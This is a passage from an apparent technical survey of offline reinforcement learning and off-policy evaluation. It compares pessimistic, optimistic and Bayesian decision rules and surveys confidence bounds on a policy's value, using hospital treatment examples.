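| Greedy (α = 0) | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Optimistic (α = 1) | 0.017 | 0.194 |

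Nearly all the regret comes from having only four records of arm 2, and more records of arm 1 would not help any of the rules. A worst case over all problems includes both columns, so it cannot favour pessimism over optimism. The earlier theorems in favour of pessimism apply only to problems where the data cover the best policy, which excludes the first column.

### Which arms the data contain

Suppose a hospital has thousands of records for two of its four drugs and almost none for the other two. A pessimistic method picks the better of the two familiar drugs, while an optimistic method picks one of the unfamiliar ones. The pessimistic method therefore makes the better choice if the familiar drugs are the two best, and the optimistic method does if they are the two worst.

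Xiao and colleagues derive bounds that express this difference. As in the earlier guarantees, pessimism has low regret if at least one good arm has many records. Optimism has low regret if there is a good arm and every arm worse than it has many records. Their bound for the greedy rule is small only if both conditions hold.

Data that favour optimism are therefore rarer. If two of the four drugs are familiar, chosen at random, pessimism has the better bound for five of the six possible pairs. The exception is when the familiar drugs are the two worst. With ten drugs, five of them familiar, pessimism has the better bound for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets.

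These comparisons concern upper bounds, so Xiao and colleagues also simulated the regret itself. With 100 arms, pessimism did best when the data contained many records of the best arm, or of the tenth best, and few of each of the others. Optimism did best when the data contained very few records of the best arm, or of the ten best, and more of the others. They then simulated two arms, with more records of the first, and varied the difference between the true means from −1 to 1. Pessimism and optimism each did best on half of these problems.

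They then drew up to 10,000 random problems for each number of arms, with half or a quarter of the arms well sampled. The share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

In hospitals, however, doctors mostly choose treatments they believe in rather than choosing at random, so good treatments are more likely to have many records. But even a good new drug starts with few records, and the simulations in which good arms are rarely sampled better represent that situation.

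### No rule is near-optimal on every problem

A rule could still stand out by coming close to the lowest achievable regret on each problem. Some rules do this in the long run in online learning, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do it with fixed data. Their benchmark for each problem is the best rule among those with near-optimal worst-case regret. Without that restriction, the benchmark would be a rule that always picks the same arm, which happens to be the best one for that problem.

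Suppose two arms have 100 records each, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the true means differ by 0.3. The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the higher average, chooses the worse arm 1.7% of the time. A rule biased towards arm 1 picks arm 2 only if its average is at least 0.2 higher. This rule chooses the worse arm 0.02% of the time if arm 1 is better and 24% of the time if arm 2 is better. The greedy rule therefore has about 80 times the regret of this biased rule when arm 1 is better, and about 80 times the regret of a rule with the opposite bias when arm 2 is better.

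The greedy rule is the best compromise between these mirror-image problems, so any other rule falls at least as far behind on one of them. The ratio gets worse with more data, and is about 1,400 with 400 records of each arm and a bias of 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that any reasonable rule can have arbitrarily larger regret than the best rule for a given problem. The ratio can be this large even when both regrets are tiny. With 400 records per arm, the greedy rule picks the worse arm about once in 90,000 tries. The result shows that no rule is best for every problem, but it does not imply that the choice of rule matters much when every arm has plenty of data.

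### Weighing regret by difficulty

Pessimism does perform better under another criterion in the same paper. For each problem, Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's regret by the lowest error one could achieve in estimating the best arm's value if told which arm it was. This error is of order 1/√n*, where n* is the number of records of the best arm.

Under pessimism, the ratio of regret to the error in estimating the best arm's value never exceeds a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. Suppose the best arm is better by 0.1 and the other arm has a single record. The greedy rule then picks the wrong arm about 46% of the time, so its average regret is about 0.046 however many records the best arm has. The error in estimating the best arm's value falls to about 0.01 with 10,000 records and 0.001 with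 a million, so the ratio keeps growing.

This criterion gives less weight to regret when the best arm has few records, which is when pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, not as proof that everyone should use it. An analyst who mainly wants to use what the records already establish has a reason to adopt the criterion, but patients who miss out on a better, little-used drug lose just as much however regret is weighted.

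### Averaging over a prior

If no rule is best on every problem, we can ask which does best on average. This requires a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how common each kind of problem is. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*. An action's *posterior mean* is its average value under the posterior.

Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves that the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest posterior mean, has the lowest possible average regret over problems drawn from the prior. An action's posterior mean is its expected outcome for a case of kind x given the data, so no other choice can do better for that case and those data. It follows that no other rule can do better on average over all cases and data sets. A penalty for uncertainty can only leave the choice unchanged or replace it with an action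 whose expected outcome is no higher.

The greedy rule in this argument uses the posterior mean of each action, whereas the one that Xiao and colleagues studied uses the raw average. A posterior mean pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the prior. Suppose the outcome in the example of treatments A and B is survival, and 4 of 5 patients survived with A and 600 of 1,000 with B. Suppose also that the prior for each treatment is equivalent to s extra patients, half of whom survived.

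| Weight of the prior | Posterior mean for A | Posterior mean for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patients | 71.4% | 60.0% | A |
| 20 patients | 56.0% | 59.8% | B |

With the stronger prior, the Bayesian greedy rule makes the same choice as pessimism without a penalty for uncertainty. It switches to that choice when the prior has the weight of about ten patients. The records of these two treatments give little basis for choosing the weight, but an analyst with data on many similar treatments could estimate it. Aouali does something similar for film recommendations, using a prior based on grouping films into five clusters.

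Averaging over problems also addresses the earlier objection that the greedy rule sometimes chooses an action because of one lucky record. If the prior is correct, the problems in which that record is misleading are balanced against others in which the rarely tried action really is better.

Aouali's bound on the average regret depends mainly on the posterior uncertainty about the best action, as the bounds for pessimism do. Such a guarantee therefore does not require a penalty if the regret is averaged over the prior. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for sequences of decisions. It analyses an algorithm that draws one model of the environment at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that model. Bounds for pessimistic methods carry over to this algorithm's average regret, even though it never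 calculates a penalty.

### What happens if the prior is wrong

Suppose an analyst uses the prior with a weight of 2 patients when the one with a weight of 20 is correct. The analyst then follows the greedy rule, picks treatment A and expects 71.4% of patients to survive. The correct expectation is 56.0%, 3.8 percentage points lower than for treatment B. A penalty for uncertainty would have prevented this mistake. The case for pessimism is therefore stronger when the analyst doubts the prior.

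Aouali's theorem assumes that the prior is right, and the thesis lists guarantees for wrong priors as an open question. Its simulations added increasingly large errors to the prior's means and covariances. The method did worse as the errors grew, but it still beat a simpler Bayesian method that learns about each action separately, especially when there were many actions. Errors in the means hurt performance more than errors in the covariances. These tests compare two ways of estimating outcomes, so they don't show whether a greedy or a pessimistic policy does better under the same wrong prior.

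Aouali compares the greedy and pessimistic policies under a correct prior, and the greedy policy does better on average, as the theorem requires. The pessimistic policy in that simulation uses a large penalty. With ten features, as in the thesis's main simulations, and an error probability of 5%, the formula subtracts more than five posterior standard deviations from each estimate. The logging policy in those simulations also chose actions uniformly at random, so the data covered the actions more evenly than the records for which people usually recommend pessimism.

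### Policies that adapt during use

Another reason not to penalise uncertainty is that a policy may be able to adapt after deployment. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that limited data leave it uncertain which environment the policy is in, as if part of the state were hidden. Each outcome after deployment gives evidence about the environment, so the best policy should base its actions on everything observed since then, not just on the current state. Their algorithm, APE-V, represents the possible environments with a group of value estimates and changes its behaviour as evidence comes in.

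*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-armed bandit to illustrate the benefit of not penalising uncertainty. The data covers only arm 0, which succeeds half the time, and the policy will make 100 decisions. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the policy picks arm 0 every time. The paper's Bayesian agent instead tries arm 1 for a while and then settles on whichever arm looks better.

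A simple version of such a policy tries arm 1 ten times and keeps it only if it succeeds at least six times. The expected number of successes in 100 decisions is as follows.

| True success rate of arm 1 | Always arm 0 | Try arm 1, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.0 | 47.1 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50.0 | 60.2 |

For a single decision, the last row would be a tie, since both arms have an expected success rate of 50%. The gain comes entirely from the chance to learn and switch. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, where the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the conservative one when arm 1 was the worse arm, but much better when arm 1 was the better arm.

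*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this setting adaptive offline reinforcement learning. The policy is still trained only on old data, but it interacts with the real environment once in use. Ten poor choices do little harm on an advertising website, but in a hospital the ten trials would be on ten patients, which brings back the ethical objection to learning by trial and error. Survival is also known only at the end of a stay, too late to help that patient. Adapting to an hourly measurement such as blood pressure would be more feasible, provided a wrong first dose does no lasting harm.

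### Good scores from wrong rewards

Benchmarks can show whether penalties help in larger problems, but their scores are easy to misread. In 2023, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported that on many benchmark data sets, offline methods learned good and safe policies even from wrong rewards, such as rewards that were all zero or had their signs reversed.

The paper attributes this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Pessimism favours policies that stay in situations the data cover over the long term, not just at the next step. Suppose the data come from a simulated walking robot, and recording stops when it falls. Staying in familiar situations then requires the robot to remain upright, so the policy learns to walk whether or not the rewards depend on walking.

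This robustness is useful if the rewards contain errors, but it also means that a pessimistic method can score well without having learned from the rewards which actions are best. A hospital could believe that a policy had learned this when it does well only because it stays close to what competent doctors already do. Retraining the policy with all rewards set to zero would be a simple check. If its performance hardly changes, the data and the penalty explain the result.

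### A Bayesian agent on 33 data sets

Ni and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural networks to predict rewards and next states, and treats each as a possible environment. The agent trains in simulated episodes, each generated by a single network from start to finish, and uses its memory of the episode so far to infer which environment it is in. It learns to maximise the average return over the networks, with no penalty for uncertainty.

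Without the penalty, the learner again overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, which conservative Q-learning and MOReL try to prevent. Ni and colleagues control this overestimation with long imagined episodes. The estimated value of an action is the sum of the predicted rewards over H steps plus γ^H times the estimated value of the state reached at the end. The last term is the most prone to overestimation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256.

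Small prediction errors accumulate over long episodes, so NEUBAY stops an episode when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. It still uses uncertainty, but to decide how far to rely on its predictions rather than to lower the value of an action.

The tests used simulated walking robots (D4RL and NeoRL), a robotic hand (Adroit), and a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

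| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 data sets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading conservative methods. That description is fair for D4RL, but in the mazes NEUBAY scored less than half as much as the best of those methods.

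NEUBAY's results depended heavily on data quality. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor policies and 5 of 7 from medium-quality policies with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets with narrow coverage. This broadly agrees with the theory that a penalty does the most harm when the data contain few good actions. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately varied data where the policy can adapt during use, and suggest bringing penalties back where safety comes first.

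### How much the penalty matters

The averages above cannot isolate the effect of a penalty, because the methods also differ in their networks, their training and the length of their imagined episodes. On the D4RL walking tasks, conservative Q-learning averaged 61.6 and the best conservative method 83.6. Both use a penalty, yet the gap between them is six times the gap between the best conservative method and NEUBAY.

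Ni and colleagues therefore also changed one feature of NEUBAY at a time. In the next table, the Adroit and AntMaze columns cover only the tasks on which NEUBAY scored above zero, three in Adroit and four in AntMaze.

| Version of NEUBAY | D4RL | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
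| Penalty of 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Episodes stop at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

On D4RL, a small penalty made almost no difference, while using 5 networks instead of 100 lowered the score by 14 points. Stopping the imagined episodes earlier lowered it by 35 points, because overestimation returned. A researcher who compared a penalised method using 100 networks with an unpenalised one using 5 could easily mistake the effect of the extra networks for the effect of the penalty.

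The results without memory only partly support the argument for adaptive policies. Memory was essential in the mazes and helped somewhat on D4RL and Adroit, but on NeoRL the agent did slightly better without it. Much of NEUBAY's performance on the walking tasks must therefore come from something other than adapting during use.

Averages also hide large effects on single tasks. With a suitable penalty, the score on one data set for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. The right penalty size differed between tasks. Heavy penalties lowered scores on 6 of 8 poor-quality data sets, but hardly changed scores on the data sets that mixed medium and expert behaviour.

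The experiment is biased against penalties because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty and kept them when they added one. A penalised version with its own tuning might have done better.

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by trying the resulting policies in the real environment and reporting the best. This is common, and the methods they compared against were tuned the same way. But an analyst with only old records cannot do it. In a hospital, it would mean treating patients under several policies to find out which settings work. The published scores therefore show what each method can achieve with good tuning, and a method that is less sensitive to its settings might be the better choice in practice.

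Some methods combine the two approaches. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) draws models at random, as a Bayesian method would, but shifts the probabilities towards models in which the policy has a low value. The learner still considers several possible environments instead of only the worst one. It becomes more pessimistic as the shift moves it further from the Bayesian average.

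### Environments unlike the training data

D4RL tests the trained policy in the same simulated environment that produced the data, so high scores are weak evidence that it would work in a hospital whose patients or treatments have changed.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained policies on recorded play from a limited number of levels of Procgen, a set of simple video games, and tested them on new levels. They ran a similar test with new instructions on a simulated shopping site. Offline methods did worse in new environments than methods that learned online. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, beat more sophisticated offline methods, including conservative ones. Making the data more varied improved performance on new levels more than adding data of the same kind.

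A later method, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), trains an agent in imagined game levels and automatically concentrates on the most informative ones. It beat behavioural cloning and the other offline methods it was compared with on held-out levels of all seven Procgen games in the study. Behavioural cloning's average returns in these games were between 2.1 and 5.3. The improvement came from a learned model and a better choice of practice levels, so it is evidence about the variety of training experience, not about whether to penalise uncertainty.

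A larger penalty also may not help in a new environment. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes that the pessimistic and greedy rules make the same choices if the penalty is the same for every case and action. In a new game level, every action may look about equally unfamiliar, and subtracting 0.1 or 10 from all their estimated values leaves their order unchanged. A penalty can help only if it differs between actions, for instance by being smaller for one that resembles something safe in the data. This fits the position in the full title of *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount.

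## Measuring how uncertain a policy's value is

Pessimistic rules and tests against a baseline both need a lower bound on a policy's value. A bound that is much too low rules out every new policy, while one that is too high no longer protects against adopting a bad one. Good bounds are hard to calculate because the value estimate can depend heavily on a few records.

### One record in a thousand

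Suppose a hospital treated 1,000 patients, and a candidate policy would assign a treatment to each. For 900 ordinary patients, the doctors chose the same treatment as the policy with probability 0.9. Of these patients, 810 received it, and 648 of those survived. The other 100 patients had an unusual condition, and the doctors chose the policy's treatment for them with probability 0.01. One patient received it and survived. The true survival rate under the policy is 80% in both groups.

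Each of the 810 ordinary records has a weight of 1.11, and the unusual one has a weight of 100. The estimated value is 0.82, and the unusual record contributes 0.10 of that. If that patient had died, the estimate would be 0.72.

The *effective sample size* expresses the problem as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of record i, or zero if the doctors and the policy chose differently. Here it is 1,000² / 11,000, or about 91, so the estimate is roughly as precise as if the hospital had followed the policy for 91 patients. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, give a simulated example in which 10,000 records have an effective size of 655. They call this a moderate mismatch between the two policies.

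The effective sample size can fail to reveal the most serious gaps in the data. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 unusual patients would have received the policy's treatment. All the nonzero weights would then be equal and the effective sample size would rise to 810, although the records would contain no outcomes under that treatment for a tenth of the patients. The estimated value would be 0.72, because the unusual patients would add no survivors to the estimate. If the analyst counted deaths instead, the estimated mortality would be 18% even if the treatment killed every unusual patient.

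An analyst who knows the propensities can avoid this by using all the patients, including those who received something else. The average of 1 divided by the propensity of the policy's choice is (900/0.9 + 100/0.01) / 1,000 = 11. Dividing 1,000 by 11 gives 91 again, whether or not the rare record exists. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) uses this average as a penalty for uncertainty, mainly for computational reasons. The penalty splits into a sum over records, so a standard supervised learning program can find the best penalised policy in one run. A penalty based on the variance of the weighted outcomes does not split this way.

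### From an estimate to a lower bound

Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for plain averages, also applies to weighted outcomes. It subtracts

b · √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where b is the largest possible weighted outcome, here 100. At δ = 0.05 this comes to 3.87, which is useless for a survival rate. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million records.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V of the weighted outcomes and subtracts

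√(2V log(2/δ) / n) + 7b log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b is now divided by n instead of √n, but with b = 100 the second term alone is still 0.86.

Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold M with M. If outcomes cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the expected clipped estimate is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. The analyst has to fix M in advance or choose it using separate records.

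Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, took the opposite route from most earlier work. Instead of deriving a bound for an existing estimator, they derived bounds for a whole family of estimators and looked for the one with the tightest bound. This led them to

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) · log(1 + λwᵢYᵢ),

written here for outcomes that are zero or positive. With λ = 1/√n, a weighted outcome of 1.11 counts as 1.09 and one of 100 counts as 45. Large weights therefore shrink gradually, with no sharp cutoff. The lower bound subtracts log(1/δ)/(λn) and then makes a slight upward correction.

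The t-test shortcut assumes the average is approximately normal and subtracts 1.645 standard errors from it. The table shows the results of all these methods on the 1,000 patients, for whom the policy's true value is 0.80.

| Method | Estimate | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed in finite samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.82 | −3.05 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.82 | −0.32 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein, weights clipped at 10 | 0.73 | 0.59 | Yes |
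| Empirical Bernstein, weights clipped at 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.75 | 0.66 | Yes |
| t-test | 0.82 | 0.65 | No |

Clipping at 2 works well here because it nearly ignores the unusual patients, in effect counting them as deaths. If the threshold M were fixed at 2, the estimate would stay near 0.72 no matter how many records the hospital collected, so M has to rise with the amount of data.

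The t-test gives a sensible answer but no guarantee. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that the analyst must estimate the variance from the same heavily weighted records as the mean, which adds further uncertainty. Researchers still use the t-test because, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes, strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

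In their article on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues measured how often such bounds fail. They drew 20 to 2,000 samples from a skewed distribution, repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size, and calculated 95% lower bounds on the mean. A strict bound never failed. The t-test bound failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while a bootstrap bound, which is calculated by resampling the data, failed about 5% of the time at every sample size. The distribution is fairly mild, though. The largest of 2,000 draws is typically about five times the mean, whereas a weighted outcome can be more than a thousand times the mean.

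### Tests with known answers

Researchers often test these methods on classification data. Each label becomes an action, and the artificial log records only whether the chosen label was right. Researchers can then compute any policy's true value from the full data. Sakhi and colleagues used the public data set kropt to compare bounds in this way. The table gives the gap between the guaranteed and the true value, as a share of the true value.

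| Bound | 256 records | 2,048 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | 100% | 65% | 26% |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein | 92% | 44% | 14% |
| Clipping, bound from Sakhi and colleagues | 36% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Constant added to each propensity | 37% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% |

The two clipping rows use the same estimator with different bounds. With 16,384 records, the better bound shrinks the gap by almost two thirds. Logarithmic smoothing adds a smaller gain, but it does not carry over directly to doubly robust scores because they can be negative.

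The bound in the first row comes from Kuzborskij and colleagues. Its estimator divides the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. In their own tests, it was the best available for choosing among three policies. On eight real data sets, the policies it selected earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while those selected by the doubly robust estimate alone earned between 0.21 and 0.91. In 100 repeated samples, four of the bounds they checked never exceeded the true value, even when the permitted error rate was high, so all four were wider than they needed to be. A fifth bound, guaranteed only for very large samples, was close to the true value on average but exceeded it too often when the permitted error rate was low.

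Tighter bounds also led to better choices in the experiments by Sakhi and colleagues. Over 110 trials, selecting by a plain estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy, which had collected the data, while selecting by a lower bound never did. Among the bounds, logarithmic smoothing found the best policy most often. On average over 200 trials, policies learned with a version of it were guaranteed 26% of the possible improvement over the logging policy and achieved 37%. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) notes a weakness in the theory, that one error term does not vanish even when the logging policy is already optimal. It changes the estimator to speed up learning from successive batches of data.

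A narrow interval can also be wrong. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared intervals on a public sample of about 10,000 recommendations from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The direct method, which relies entirely on a model of outcomes, put another policy's click rate between 0.438% and 0.474%, but the recorded rate was 0.420%. Intervals based on weighting included the recorded rate but were 0.8 percentage points wide, which is about 20 times the width of the direct method's interval and nearly twice the click rate.

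This is weaker evidence against the direct method than it looks. If the recorded rate also comes from about 10,000 impressions, it is based on about 42 clicks and has a standard error of about 0.065 percentage points, much more than the 0.018 points by which the interval missed. A test on forest-cover data is more convincing because the labels give the true value. The direct method's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688, while the true value was 0.729. In simulations, the method's error was about 0.10 and did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000.

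A valid 95% interval may reach 95% coverage only on average over many possible data sets, so coverage may be lower for the one data set a hospital has. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, construct prediction intervals that, with high probability, reach the intended coverage for the data set at hand. They tested the method in simulations.

### Dropping cases, reporting a range or giving no answer

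An analyst can remove the extreme weight by *trimming*, which means dropping cases whose propensity is below some cutoff. Without the 100 unusual patients, the estimate for the invented hospital is 0.80 with an effective sample size of 810. This estimate is more precise, but it describes only ordinary patients, and a user who sees only the final figure may not notice. If the cutoff depends on the policy's own choices, the estimates for two policies may also cover different groups of patients, which makes the comparison unfair.

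Trimming is less of a problem if the policy abstains on the trimmed cases. Suppose the doctors keep treating the unusual patients, 70 of whom survived under their care. The combined policy has an estimated value of 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79 for all 1,000 patients. The unusual patients now have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 909. The hospital could use this combined policy, but 0.79 is not an estimate of the original policy's value.

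Reporting a range leaves both the policy and the population unchanged. If nothing is known about how the unusual patients would fare, their survival lies between 0 and 100%, and the policy's value is between 0.72 and 0.82, before allowing for sampling error. The combined policy's value of 0.79 falls inside this range, so the range doesn't show which policy is better. Data from more ordinary patients will not narrow it.

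The lower end of such a range needs no special treatment when the logging policy never took some of the actions. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that its lower bound still holds in that case, because the missing outcomes count as zero. This guarantee does not extend to an upper bound, or to a lower bound on a quantity that can be negative, such as the difference between two policies' values.

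The remaining option is to give no estimate. In the tests by Kuzborskij and colleagues, one simple bound was too wide to select any policy on seven of the eight real data sets. Giving no estimate prevents a bad decision based on noise, but it leaves the current policy in place even if a better one exists. Users may also be tempted to relax the standard. On two data sets every bound was uninformative at an error rate of 1%, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised the rate to 5%. That is harmless when comparing methods, but a hospital that did the same after seeing its results would lose the guarantee.

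Refusals may be common where the possible gains are small. Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack studied push notifications with about five variants, sent nearly at random, so a policy that picks one variant per user matches only about a fifth of the log. With correctly calculated intervals, none of their candidate policies beat the existing one.

A refusal is more useful if it comes with a reason. At a propensity of 0.01, the invented hospital would need about 100,000 patients to observe 100 unusual patients who received the policy's treatment. If doctors gave that treatment to 10% of unusual patients, 10,000 patients would be enough.

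### Weights over a long horizon

Weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, which causes the curse of horizon described earlier. Suppose a policy for septic shock makes a choice each hour for 120 hours, and doctors make the same choice with a fixed probability each time. The table shows how many of 3,608 patients, the number in the Californian OVISS records, would receive treatment that matches the policy for all 120 hours.

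| Hourly agreement with the doctors | Expected complete matches |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1,080 |
| 95% | 8 |
| 90% | 0.01 |

Even a policy that rarely departs from current practice soon has almost no complete records to support it.

Thomas and colleagues show how this affects lower bounds. They recorded 100,000 attempts at mountain car, the hill-climbing problem described earlier, each limited to 20 steps. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. The largest weighted return they observed was 316, and the average was 0.191.

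| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it applies only if a single policy collected all the data. Thomas and colleagues propose a method that clips the weighted returns. It uses a twentieth of the data to choose the clipping threshold, which was about 100 here, and the rest to calculate the bound.

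They also tried it on a simulator built from a large company's website data, with up to 20 advertisements per visitor. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million visitor records, the 95% confidence lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement. Five million records raised the lower bound to 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that much data within weeks, which no hospital could do.

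Other methods avoid multiplying weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds all the value functions in a chosen class that are consistent with the data, and reports the lowest and highest values they give the policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) repeatedly resamples the records, fits a model of the environment to each resample and uses the spread of the predictions as an interval. This bootstrap needs far less data, but if the model is biased, the interval can be narrow and wrong, as with the direct method.

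Methods that work backwards from the last step, such as pessimistic value iteration, have a different problem, because uncertainty about later steps accumulates in the earlier ones. Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL*, argue that much of this accumulated uncertainty is often irrelevant. Suppose a hospital compares a new drug with the doctors' usual one. The new drug adds an immediate benefit of 0.05, and both lead to the same ward, where later care is worth between 0.6 and 0.8. The total is then between 0.65 and 0.85 for the new drug and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the usual one. The standard interval subtracts opposite ends of these ranges, which puts the difference between −0.15 and 0.25. But the ward's value is the same for both drugs, so it cancels and the difference is 0.05.

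The method estimates how much a departure from the logging policy changes the probabilities of the next states. It multiplies the uncertainty about each later state by the size of that change. If a choice doesn't affect the next state, uncertainty about later states doesn't widen the interval. If it does, as when an operation sends patients to intensive care, the interval widens. The analyst must also allow for error in the estimated change, multiplied by the largest possible future value, so the method narrows the interval only slightly when transitions are poorly known.

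Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with two short chains of states, where one action gave the best immediate reward but led to the worse chain. Its intervals were narrower than the standard ones, especially for policies close to the logging policy. When used to learn a policy from data in which the harmful action made up 80% of choices, the method did worse than ordinary pessimistic value iteration with few records and better with more. In a grid-navigation problem, where nearly every action changes the next state, the two methods performed about equally. Both are toy problems, and the benefit in a hospital would depend on how often treatments leave a patient's next state unchanged.

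### Choosing how much change to allow for

More records from the old setting reduce sampling error but do not show how large a change to expect, so the radius r of an ambiguity set has to come from other evidence.

Past changes can help in choosing r. Suppose a hospital knows how far survival shifted in 19 comparable hospitals and sets r to the largest shift. If its own shift is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, r will be large enough with probability 95%. But few hospitals have 19 good comparisons, and sampling error inflates the observed shifts. Even if true survival stayed at 80%, rates measured in 100 patients before and 100 after would typically differ by several points.

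*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated forecasts. A model learns a radius that depends on current conditions and aims to cover a chosen share of forecast errors. For a 95% target, training penalizes each unit by which an error exceeds the radius 19 times as heavily as each unit by which the radius exceeds the error. The method then adjusts the radius to improve the resulting decisions, so the final radius may not cover exactly 95% of errors.

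An analyst with no record of past shifts can instead judge how likely each feature is to stay the same. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) converts these probabilities into weights in the ambiguity set. For a feature with five categories, a probability of 90% gives a weight of log 36, or 3.6, and a probability of 50% gives 1.4. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the result depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

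Data from the new setting are the most direct evidence. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) considers a proposal to choose the size of the set of populations by checking which policy works best in the new population. It supports using such data but suggests that the policy may be too cautious when the mix of cases has changed a lot. A set large enough to include the new population would also include many populations where the policy will never be used.

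*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead uses data from the new setting to correct an existing predictive model, so the radius has to cover only the remaining error. One part of the radius covers error in the correction, and the other covers error from representing the predicted distribution with a limited number of simulated outcomes. Both parts shrink towards zero as the numbers of new observations and simulated outcomes grow. A hospital can obtain outcomes from the new setting only by treating patients there, so it still has to base the radius for its first policy on past changes or judgement.
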